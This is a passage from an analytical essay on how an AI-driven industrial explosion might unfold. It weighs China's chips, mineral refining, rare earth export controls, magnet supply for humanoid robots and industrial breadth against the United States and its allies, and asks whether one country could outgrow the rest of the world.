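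Huawei's long-term plan is to stack dies vertically, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools it needs, but its first stacked AI chip isn't due until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack dies in 2028, using a much denser process.

### What China could automate with its own chips

About 990,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use memory that is probably Chinese. Each performs about 1 petaflop per second, which at Binder's central estimate is enough to control one robot around the clock. The chips could run nearly a million robots, or do the office work of about 4 million people. The world's factories can make enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, so the supply of these gears would limit Chinese robot production before the supply of chips did.

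If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the same chips could control only 99,000 robots. That is still more than the world's current yearly output of humanoids, but those chips would also be in demand for office work and AI research. China might then use its chips where they were worth most and leave much of its factory work to people and ordinary industrial robots, which need little computing.

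China is in a much stronger position in the older chips that manage power, read sensors and control motors. It made 40 percent of the world's supply of these chips in 2025, according to Rhodium Group, and will have about half of the capacity by 2030. A humanoid may use about 1,000 of them, so ten million humanoids would need 10 billion, or about 1 percent of all the chips the world buys in a year. China could easily get enough, and other countries probably could too unless China stopped exporting.

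Electricity wouldn't be a problem for China either. Huawei's 2025 system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, but Rhodium Group estimates that China will still have enough spare power in 2030 to match America's total computing capacity.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. At the central estimate of the computing power needed, those chips could replace 100 to 160 million workers. Even if the need were ten times greater, they could control more than 2 million robots. Huawei would still produce less computing power in 2030 than Nvidia did in 2026.

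## Minerals, refining and export controls

China can restrict the metals that other countries need for chips, batteries and motors, much as the United States restricts the chips that China can buy. This power comes mainly from its refineries. Electric Energy Online (2026) reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 percent. The ores are more widely spread, and running out of them is a separate problem that would affect every country.

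### Whether the earth holds enough

Miners usually dig the richest ore first, so mining gets more expensive as that ore runs out. Binder assumes that halving an ore's grade (its share of metal) doubles the capital a mine needs per tonne of metal, because the mine has to dig up and crush twice as much rock. Smelting costs don't change, since mines first turn their ore into a concentrate of standard strength.

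Falling ore grades matter most for copper. The average ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tonnes, as much as people have ever mined.

| Size of the economy | Copper content of the ore | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
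| Today | 0.49% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.3 |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is optimistic, because an economy ten times as large that used copper as today's does would need about 7 billion more tonnes, and the world's copper resources are estimated at 5 to 6 billion, including undiscovered deposits. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably breaks down around this point.

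Aluminium would therefore have to replace much of the copper. It makes up about 8 percent of the earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable in most factory machines but would be awkward in a robot's wrist.

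Iron matters more than copper to a fast-growing economy, and it is plentiful. Even in an economy ten times as large, iron mines would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Binder calculates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the maximum growth rate under emergency running only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

Cheap oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, and Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than today's technology can recover. Gas and coal would last longer, and one reader pointed out that factories can turn both into oil. Depletion therefore matters mostly because it would push the economy towards energy sources that take more equipment to build.

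The same reader raised gold and silver, which Binder's analysis leaves out. In the reader's quick calculation, extracting today's output of the two metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy's output. Miners would have to do this only after exhausting every good deposit, and electronics makers could first buy some of the gold now held in jewellery and bank vaults. Silver is a harder case because industry already uses more than half of it, much of it in solar panels. But copper can do the same job in many products, so a shortage of gold or silver seems unlikely to stop the first few doublings.

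The speed of mining is a bigger worry than its cost. At a growth rate of 0.59, an economy becomes ten times as large in about four years, while a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that even with ordinary growth, copper supply in 2035 will fall about 25 percent short of demand. Much of the wait for a new mine comes from exploration, financing and permits. AGI and a willing government could shorten these stages, but Binder's model doesn't test by how much.

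### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, but rich deposits are not. *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Johnston, 2026), puts world reserves at more than 85 million tonnes and 2025 mine output at 390,000 tonnes. At that rate the reserves would last over 200 years. China has about half of the reserves and mined 270,000 tonnes of the 2025 output.

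Strong magnets need neodymium and praseodymium, and those that have to work at high temperatures also need a little dysprosium or terbium. *Rare Earth Elements*, a report by the IEA, describes how ore becomes a magnet:

1. A mine crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. Some clay deposits skip this step, because a chemical solution can wash the rare earths straight out of them.
2. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate, removes impurities and produces a mixed rare earth compound.
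3. A refinery separates the mixture into individual oxides. The elements are so alike that it has to repeat the separation many times, using a solvent that picks up some of them slightly more readily than others.
4. Another plant turns the oxides into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt.
5. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into flakes and mills them to powder. It then presses the powder into shape, heats it until the grains fuse (sintering), and cuts, coats and magnetizes the result.

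In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of sintered magnets. Geology can't explain why its share is higher in the stages after mining, and its lead in magnets is fairly new. In 2005 China and Japan each made about half of the world's sintered magnets.

China depends on Myanmar for some of its dysprosium and terbium. Myanmar mined more than 40 percent of the world's supply of these metals in 2024 and sends its raw material to China for processing, but the border closed at the end of that year and reopened only gradually.

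Binder considers dysprosium the tightest limit among the rare earths, because ores contain the elements in fixed proportions. Getting enough could require processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and throwing most of them away. That would be expensive and polluting, but a rich automated economy could afford it.

### Gallium, germanium and graphite

Gallium is used in radar, LEDs and some high-speed chips. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), China made 99 percent of the world's new gallium in 2025, about 900 tonnes. Most of it is a by-product of processing bauxite, or aluminium ore, and the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium between 2013 and 2016. Idle plants outside China could produce about 100 tonnes a year, five times what the United States uses.

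Germanium, a by-product of zinc and coal, is used in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) names China as the leading producer, but there is no reliable figure for China's share because few companies publish their output.

Graphite forms the anode, one of the two electrodes in a lithium-ion battery. According to IISD's *Commodity profile natural graphite* (2026), China mined 79 percent of the world's graphite in 2015 and 78 percent in 2024, while total output grew by about three-quarters. Battery makers can use synthetic graphite instead of mined graphite, but Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What is graphite* puts China's share of anode manufacturing capacity at more than 90 percent.

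A battery made outside China may still contain Chinese graphite. In the first nine months of 2025, South Korea received 40 percent of China's exports of the purified graphite used in anodes, according to Stewart's *Graphite (Natural)* (2026). An American robot maker that bought Korean batteries to avoid China might still depend on it through its battery supplier.

### Export controls since 2010

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, although China denied ordering an embargo. Japan responded by helping to finance an Australian company's mine and Malaysian refinery. Japanese manufacturers also learned to use less, and the IEA reports that Japan's total rare earth demand fell by 30 percent from its 2010 level.

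Japan was less successful at keeping its magnet industry, which made only about 5 percent of the world's sintered magnets by 2024. In January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. By then, fifteen years of effort had reduced Japan's dependence on Chinese supplies but not ended it, though for most of that time those supplies were cheap and Japan was under little pressure to replace them.

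China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. That year it also banned exports of its rare earth processing technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. In December 2024 it stopped all sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Compound Semiconductor's *China suspends US export ban on Ga and Ge and Sb* describes this as retaliation for American controls on memory chips.

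American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, despite China's ban on exports to the United States and its near-monopoly on world supply. The average price rose by only about 30 percent. China lifted the ban in November, too late to explain most of this. Buyers probably got Chinese gallium through other countries, which is easy because a whole year's imports cost $15 million and would fit in a couple of trucks.

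The germanium ban did more damage. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, and the European price doubled. American imports of germanium dioxide rose, so the total amount of germanium imported fell by only about a quarter. Tolcin thinks buyers were rushing to get dioxide from Canada before possible tariffs, so they may not be able to repeat this.

The export licences China introduced on 4 April 2025 had a much larger effect. They covered sales to every country of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed plants, and Ford shut its Chicago factory for a week. Elon Musk said the licences were also affecting Tesla's Optimus robot.

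Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, but carmakers had few rare-earth magnets in stock and could not quickly redesign their motors. The disruption eased once China granted more export licences, so the episode is good evidence of how quickly a cut-off does damage, but not of how long manufacturers would need to adapt. In April 2026 European buyers were still paying about five times the Chinese price for dysprosium and terbium.

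In October 2025 China announced much wider rules. They covered five more rare earths and processing equipment, and required licences even for trade in foreign-made parts that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the value of the rare earth market. That figure counts the whole value of cars, aircraft and electronics that use rare earths, so actual losses would be smaller if manufacturers found substitutes, as German industry did when it lost Russian gas.

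China paused the October rules the following month, after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). These short extensions maintain the threat of renewed controls while the two governments negotiate a trade deal.

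Several controls stayed in force throughout. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users never stopped.

| Chinese control | Announced or introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
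| Ban on dual-use sales to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force, with general licences for selected exporters |
| Wider rare earth rules, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### New mines, refineries and magnet plants

Other countries have started to reduce China's share of rare earth refining. It fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. The United States refined 120 tonnes in 2021 and 8,900 tonnes in 2025, which was still less than a fifth of what it mined that year. According to Industrial Info Resources, the US government has bought a 15 percent stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare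 earth mine and is expanding into magnets.

Outside China, planned magnet production lags well behind planned mining. Based on IEA figures, countries other than China will need roughly 55,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035. The table compares this demand with the output of existing and announced projects outside China.

| Stage | Yearly output by 2035 (tonnes) | Share of demand outside China |
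|---|---|---|
| Mining | Over 50,000 | About 90% or more |
| Refining | Under 40,000 | About 70% |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | About 18,000 | About a third |

Closing these gaps would cost around $60 billion over ten years, not much more than TSMC planned to invest in 2026 alone. Refineries outside the leading countries cost 20 to 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Private companies hesitate to pay this because China could lower its prices at any time, but their customers could easily afford the extra cost. If rare earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1 percent more.

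Equipment and experience are harder to buy. Few companies outside China make the machines for separating rare earths or pressing magnets, and delivery can take several years. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the example of grain boundary diffusion, a heavily patented process for improving magnets. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for it, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. New producers also have to adjust their process until the product passes customers' tests.

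The IEA lists gaps in basic knowledge outside China, such as data on how rare earths behave during separation, and AGI using automated laboratories might fill them fairly quickly. Governments could override patents in an emergency. But someone would still have to build the processing equipment, which China has also placed under export controls.

Gallium supplies would be much quicker to replace because the amounts are tiny and several countries have idle plants. Companies have also announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government has put $29.9 million into a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Replacing graphite supplies would require more construction. A planned mine in Alaska would produce 175,000 tonnes a year, more than twice what the United States uses, but the graphite would still need processing in anode plants, and only a handful of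 companies outside China make equipment for those plants.

### Magnets for robots

Humanoid robots would use a small share of the world's magnets at first. If each one needs 3 kilograms of magnets, about as much as an electric car's motor, ten million would need 30,000 tonnes. Rare earths make up roughly 30 percent of a magnet's weight, so the robots would need 9,000 tonnes of rare earths, a tenth of the magnet rare earths that the world used in 2024.

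Countries other than China make 6 percent of the world's sintered magnets. If three-quarters of all magnet rare earths go into sintered magnets, those countries' magnets contain about 4,000 tonnes of rare earths, enough for more than 4 million humanoids a year. Existing gear factories could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Robot makers would struggle to get these magnets at short notice, because car, aircraft and weapons makers already use them. A government would have to ration them, and magnet makers would need time to cut new shapes for robot motors. Dysprosium would be even scarcer, since China and Myanmar mine most of it and China does nearly all the refining. Robot makers could use dysprosium-free magnets in joints that stay cool enough.

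Motors made without rare earths could free up rare earth magnets for robots. Some electric cars already use such motors, and they would suit pumps, conveyor belts and other fixed machines, but they are usually bulkier or less efficient. Motors with rare earth magnets use about 20 to 40 percent less energy than ordinary ones. Ferrite magnets, the common alternative, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. A robot's arm has to carry the weight of its own motors, so humanoids should be among the last machines to switch.

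A complete cut-off at the start of a robot build-up would therefore probably delay it by months, while governments rationed magnets and manufacturers redesigned motors. A later cut-off, when countries outside China were trying to make tens of millions of robots a year, would delay it by years. All the magnet production those countries have planned for 2035 would be enough for about 20 million robots, and only if none went to cars, wind turbines or machine tools. They would need several times as many magnet plants, and the equipment for those plants now takes years to arrive. A delay of two to four years seems a reasonable guess, given that America's emergency rubber industry took four years and AI could shorten some of the work.

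Stockpiles could cheaply cover much of that time. The IEA puts the net cost of holding a year's worth of exposed magnet rare earth imports, for all countries outside China, at around $200 million. That stock would last only about nine months if use grew at 0.59 a year. In early 2026 the US government announced a minerals stockpile called Project Vault, which USGS (2026) says focuses on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals.

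Stockpiling magnets for robots would cost even less relative to what is at stake. Rare earths make up about 40 percent of a magnet's cost, and at 2025 rare earth prices the 3 kilograms of magnets in a humanoid robot cost very roughly $200. Magnets for ten million humanoids would cost about $2 billion. The United States considered buying 450 tonnes of magnet blocks in 2025, enough for 150,000 humanoids. Ten million would need 30,000 tonnes, more than a tenth of the world's yearly output, and most of that would have to come from China before any cut-off.

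## The breadth of Chinese industry

Magnets are one of many products that China makes more of than any other country. Industrial breadth is the range of goods a country can make for itself, from refined metals to finished machines. It matters in an industrial explosion because foreign governments cannot withhold goods that a country makes itself.

### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure of a country's industry is its share of world manufacturing. Statisticians usually calculate it from value added, which is what factories sell minus what they spend on materials and parts. According to World Bank data cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026), China accounts for about 28 percent of the total, the United States for 17 percent, the eurozone for 15 and Japan for 5.

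China reached this position quickly. According to an announcement by the UN's industrial development agency in Scoop's *China* (2010), China had just overtaken Japan for second place, with 15.6 percent to America's 19. China's share peaked at 30 percent in 2021 and 2022, according to the World Bank figures in Opportimes (2025). The share has fallen since then, but Chinese factories probably aren't making less. The figures are in dollars, so they drop when the yuan weakens or Chinese companies cut prices, and Chinese factory prices fell for more than three years from late 2022. Xinhua's *China drives over 30% of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (2025) reports the industry minister's claim that China would contribute over 30 percent of global manufacturing growth in those years.

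A large share could come from just a few products, so it helps to look at industries separately. *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (Ostertag, 2026), a report for the American think tank ITIF, finds that China makes nearly a quarter of the world's output in ten advanced industries and leads in seven of them. ITIF also uses a location quotient, which is an industry's share of a country's economy divided by its share of the world economy. Manufacturing was 24.9 percent of China's GDP in 2024, according to ANDAMAN PARTNERS's *Why China Remains Central to Global Supply Chains* (2025). The world figure is 15.6 percent, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, so China's location quotient for all manufacturing is about 1.6. America's is about 0.6, because manufacturing is only a tenth of its GDP.

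Another measure, the share of inputs that come from home, is unreliable. In OECD figures for 2018, foreign suppliers accounted for roughly 17 percent of the value of China's exports but only about 10 percent of America's, which makes the United States look more self-sufficient. But American exports contain a lot of domestic oil, software and design work. The measure also weights inputs by price, so a magnet worth a few dollars barely affects the result, even if a motor can't run without it.

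### The claim to have every industrial category

Chinese officials often say that China is the only country with every category in the UN's industrial classification. Miao Wei, then the industry minister, said so at a news conference in September 2019 (Yang, 2019, *China becomes world leader in industrial economy scale*). A few weeks later, China Daily's *Innovation key to industrial upgrading* (2019) put the totals at 41 divisions, 207 groups and 666 classes, and attributed these categories to the UN's International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC).

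Those numbers fit China's own list, the Standardization Administration of China's *Industrial classification for national economic activities* (2017), in which mining, manufacturing and utilities make up 41 divisions, numbered 6 to 46. They can't come from the UN's list, ISIC, which has only 419 classes for the whole economy, including farming, banking and hairdressing. China's list draws on ISIC but is labelled "not equivalent", and the Shanghai Bureau of Statistics' *Classification of the Sectors of the National Economy* explains that the government also took into account the characteristics of China's economy. The Chinese list has separate classes for instant noodles, yellow rice wine and traditional Chinese musical instruments.

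A country will naturally have every industry on a list that its own statisticians wrote to describe its economy. The United States could make a similar claim about the 398 industries in Binder's American data. China probably also makes something in every industrial class on the UN's list, but several other large economies may too.

The categories are also broad. ISIC puts all electronic components and circuit boards in one class, so a country that makes only simple resistors counts the same in that class as one that makes Nvidia's processors. Another class covers every machine for cutting or forming metal, from a basic drill press to a machine that shapes jet engine blades.

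Ukrainian News' *China world's biggest producer of over 220 types of industrial goods* reports a Communist Party official's statement that China leads the world in producing more than 220 goods, including cars and computers. China's official list of major products has about 500 entries, so other countries lead in more than half of them.

Even a weak domestic industry is useful in an embargo. A country that already makes mediocre gears has factories, engineers and customers to build on, and it can use the mediocre gears in the meantime. As the earlier example of a lost import showed, using an expensive substitute immediately does far less harm than waiting years for one. A broad industrial base gives a country more of these substitutes, although a poor substitute doesn't help if the product has to be accurate to work at all.

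### Nearby suppliers and spare capacity

Having suppliers close together shortens each design cycle. *Beyond subsidies* (Fan, 2026) reports that only about 20 percent of the components in Unitree's robots are foreign, and attributes the company's fast redesigns, reliable deliveries and low costs to its close network of suppliers. Rhodium Group makes the same point about China's electronics industry as a whole. Chinese companies have developed more than 400 humanoid robot models, over half the world's total by official figures, so their suppliers get a lot of practice.

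AI could make nearby suppliers more valuable by speeding up design. Suppose a robot maker takes two weeks to redesign a joint, then waits one week for a test part from a local supplier or three weeks for one from abroad. Each round takes 21 days with the local supplier and 35 with the foreign one, so a company that buys locally can test about 1.7 times as many designs. If AI cuts the redesign to one day, the rounds take 8 and 22 days, and the company that buys locally can test 2.75 times as many. Air freight or a good 3D printer would narrow the gap, but heavy or specialized parts would still take time.

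China also has idle factories that it could redirect. According to official figures, it used about 75 percent of its industrial capacity in 2024. America's rate was only slightly higher, but China has more industry, so its total idle capacity is larger. If every Chinese factory could run at full capacity, the extra output would equal about half of everything American factories make. That would require more materials, power and buyers, and some of the idle plants are probably old or make things nobody needs.

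Construction is a good example of capacity that China could redirect. The country's housing slump cut its cement output by about a quarter between 2020 and 2024. The kilns, cranes and building crews once used for apartment blocks could be used to build factories instead.

### How close China is to a fast-growing economy

In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the United States first has to shift its mix of industries towards machinery and metals. China starts with a more suitable mix. The table compares the American mix with the fastest-growing one in the paper. The last column, a rough calculation from 2024 output, shows how much of a typical product China makes compared with the United States, adjusted for the size of China's economy, which is about 1.3 times as large at comparable prices.

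| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix | Increase needed | China's output for its size (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times | 3 (machine tools, by value) |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times | 10 (steel) |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times | 16 (cement) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 times | 2 (vehicles) |

For its size, China already makes about as much steel as the fastest-growing mix requires. It also has more than enough cement, though this overstates its lead in construction because Chinese builders use a lot of concrete and much of it goes into housing. But China would need about five times as much machinery as it has now, or somewhat less if Chinese machines are cheaper than American ones of the same quality. Binder's mix also needs about six times America's present share of electronics and fabricated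 metal products, and China is strong in both.

China also invests about 40 percent of its GDP, nearly twice the American share and much closer to the 50 percent that Binder assumes for the change-over. These comparisons suggest that China could complete the change-over sooner than the United States, perhaps by a year or more. Nobody has run Binder's model on Chinese data, so this is only a guess.

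### PrimeBOT's 37 days

PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of consumer robots, shows how fast assembly can grow when the parts are available. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that its assembly capacity rose from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days, doubling about every eight days. At 240 a day, the company could make about 88,000 robots a year.

*PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026), a state media report, cites a company statement that PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in 14 days, an average of 357 a day. This doesn't fit neatly with the company's other numbers. Capacity may have kept growing, or the figure of 240 may cover only one of several production lines.

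The robots start at 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000, and PrimeBOT sells them as companions and assistants for homes, shops and schools. They are far from able to replace a factory worker. Growing fast from ten robots a day is also easy, since a company can add workers and benches without building a new factory. Another 37 days of growth at the same rate would take PrimeBOT to more than 2 million robots a year, four times the number of full-sized humanoids that the world's reducer factories could supply. Robots this cheap probably use simpler gears, but their suppliers would also have to build new factories at some point. The example is therefore good evidence that China's parts suppliers can support a sudden start, but it gives little indication of how long such growth could last.

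### What China has to buy abroad

China imports about 70 percent of its oil and 80 percent of its iron ore. Doubling its steel output with imported ore would take roughly another 1.2 billion tonnes a year, more than Australia, the largest exporter, now exports. China could use more scrap and more of its own low-grade ore. It also mines half the world's coal, which it can burn for power or turn into liquid fuel. These alternatives would all require more equipment, but they would allow growth to continue. The United States has the advantage in raw materials because it produces about as much oil and iron ore as it uses.

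Machine tools may be a more serious weakness. They cut and shape metal parts, including the parts of other machine tools. China makes about a third of the world's machine tools by value, more than any other country, but buys many of its most accurate ones from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Chinese companies held less than a tenth of their home market for top-end machines, according to estimates from the late 2010s. Their share has probably risen since, but the best machines need very precise bearings, guide rails and electronic controls, many of which Chinese makers have long imported.

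An embargo wouldn't disable the top-end machines China has already imported, which can last for decades. But if Chinese industry grew at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, it would more than triple in two years, while the number of these machines would not grow. China would have to save them for the work that needed them most, such as making better machine tools.

China's investment also produces less growth than it used to. In the 2000s China invested about 40 percent of its GDP and grew by about 10 percent a year, so each extra dollar of yearly output took $4 of investment. It still invests about 40 percent but now grows by about 5 percent, so each extra dollar takes $8. A project paper from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes China's industrial system as complete but finds that inefficient investment remains a problem. The United States also needs about $8, so China has lost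 an advantage but has not fallen behind. Automation could restore some of that advantage, because returns tend to fall when a country keeps adding machines without adding workers to run them.

China also makes far more than its own people buy, and its goods trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025. Rhodium Group argues that if the United States and its partners closed their markets to Chinese connected devices, China's scale could become a burden, leaving factories without buyers. Losing those customers would hurt China most before an industrial explosion, because it would then have fewer robot and battery factories to start from. Once automated factories were mainly supplying each other, foreign consumers would matter much less.

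### Can China lead an AI-driven industrial revolution?

In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Stanford University economists Guo and Xu (2026) base most of their argument on demand and institutions. They argue that high American wages encourage companies to automate, while China suffers from weak demand, too many factories, falling prices and high unemployment. They also warn that state borrowing to pay for AI and chips adds to China's already heavy debt.

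Their argument about wages is partly right, since a robot saves less money where wages are low. But Chinese factories already install most of the world's new industrial robots, and if AGI made robots far more productive, they would be worth buying even at Chinese wages. The idle factories that Guo and Xu count as a weakness would then be useful. A government that wanted to outgrow a rival could also place the orders itself, as governments did for tanks and synthetic rubber in the Second World War, though it might waste a lot of money.

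Guo and Xu also argue that every industrial revolution so far has begun under "advanced democratic capitalism". This is hard to reconcile with late 18th-century Britain, where only a small minority of men could vote, or with Germany's rise in chemicals and electrical engineering under an emperor. Their comparison with the Soviet Union is better. The Soviet Union could concentrate its resources on a project like Sputnik but couldn't keep up with a long series of inventions that built on each other. Unlike the Soviet Union, China has private companies that compete fiercely and sell to the whole world. Fan adds that more than 5.2 million people earned bachelor's degrees in science, engineering and related subjects in China between 2020 and 2022.

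Their argument is most convincing on computing power. They estimate that America has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent, and export controls make it hard for China to catch up. This gap could decide which country gets AGI first, and perhaps how many robots China could run.

These arguments are stronger against China inventing the most important AI than against China building things with it. Binder's growth rates require no inventions beyond AGI itself. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar split, with the United States betting on the most capable models and China on using good-enough AI throughout its economy. It concludes that the United States is still ahead overall, but that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse.

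### The United States and its allies

According to Rhodium Group, the United States can't match the scale of Chinese industry on its own, but a coalition could. The table compares China with the United States alone, and with the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan combined. Most figures are for 2024, and those for machine tools are approximate.

| | China | United States | US and allies |
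|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing | 28% | 17% | About 41% |
| Steel (million tonnes) | 1,005 | 80 | 375 |
| Motor vehicles (millions) | 31 | 11 | 37 |
| Share of world machine tools, by value | About a third | Under a tenth | Over half |

The manufacturing total leaves out European countries outside the eurozone, and including them would raise it to around 45 percent. The coalition's manufacturing output is therefore worth about one and a half times China's. Without the United States, the coalition's share would be about 24 percent, less than China's, so neither the United States nor its allies could match China without the other.

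mattparlmer, in *Blitzrobotik*, claims that the United States has "no slack industrial capacity" for weapons, let alone for civilian goods, and that companies now go to China mainly because its manufacturing is more sophisticated. The writer runs a company that sells automation equipment and would gain from the subsidies the essay recommends. The first claim also looks too strong, since more than a fifth of American industrial capacity was idle in 2024. But an idle paper mill can't make gearboxes, and the United States has few spare plants in the industries that would need to grow most.

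The coalition has nearly everything that China lacks. It makes the best chips and the machines that print them, the most accurate machine tools and gears, and most of the large gas turbines. It also has Australia and Canada as friendly suppliers of ore. But it makes just over a third as much steel as China, and it can't yet refine enough rare earths or make enough magnets, battery materials and solar panels for its own needs. Its members could probably learn to make all of these, but they would first have to build the kinds of plants China already has.

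Coordination may be just as hard. China's government can direct banks, state companies and local officials towards one goal, even if it wastes money. No government can do that across the coalition. Its members have different interests in China, where many German and Japanese companies make a good part of their sales. The United States also put tariffs on steel and cars from its own allies in 2025. *Blitzrobotik* recommends stopping the flow of German robot technology to China, but says that this would immensely damage the German economy and that the United States would have to pay compensation.

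Rhodium Group recommends that the partners set common security standards and combine their demand, so that a magnet or battery factory in one country has reliable customers in all of them. This would reassure companies that fear cheaper Chinese competition, but the suppliers would still be far apart. A robot could have gears from Japan, batteries from Korea and a computer from the United States, and its most advanced chips would come from Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

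## Whether one country could pull ahead

Which country leads an industrial explosion will depend partly on when each one starts. In Binder's example of an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of an otherwise equal rival. That ratio would stay the same if both countries grew at the same rate, and would increase only if the leader grew faster.

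### How a lead could grow

A lasting difference in building speed would be enough for one country to pull ahead. On the earlier estimates, a country that takes one year to build a factory would grow at a rate of 0.59 a year, and a country that takes two would grow at 0.49. The faster builder would pull ahead by a factor of 1.6 in five years and 2.7 in ten.

Davidson describes a more dramatic possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). After AGI, a country could turn its output into more workers as well as more machines and research, so its growth rate might rise as its output rose. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

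Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By this formula its output becomes infinite on some future date, which no real economy could manage. But halfway to that date it already has three times the smaller country's output, and nine-tenths of the way there it has 11 times. The smaller country hasn't even doubled by then.

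Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. AGI might raise the leading country's share above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, America's share would go from 25 to 73 percent.

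The United States and its allies already have more than half of world GDP but only 41 to 45 percent of world manufacturing, which is probably a better guide to who could build robots and factories quickly. The United States alone has 17 percent of world manufacturing, and China has 28 percent. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year (about 80 percent annually), the United States would take 2.7 years to match the manufacturing of the rest of the world combined, and China would take 1.6 years, assuming no growth elsewhere.

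Davidson's main doubt is that followers could copy the technologies the leader has to invent. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from other countries. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

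A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would decline once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But a country with 1 percent of world output would have to grow 99-fold to match everyone else, and it would need imports for most of that time. This would take nearly eight years at a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, or under seven months if output doubled monthly.

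A single company would have to grow even more than a country to pull ahead. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it could overtake the rest of the world in nine months. If its capital grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, doubling about every 14 months, it would need about ten years, even if nobody else grew.

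Others could also catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. But rivals who saw this coming would have a strong reason to claim their own share.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

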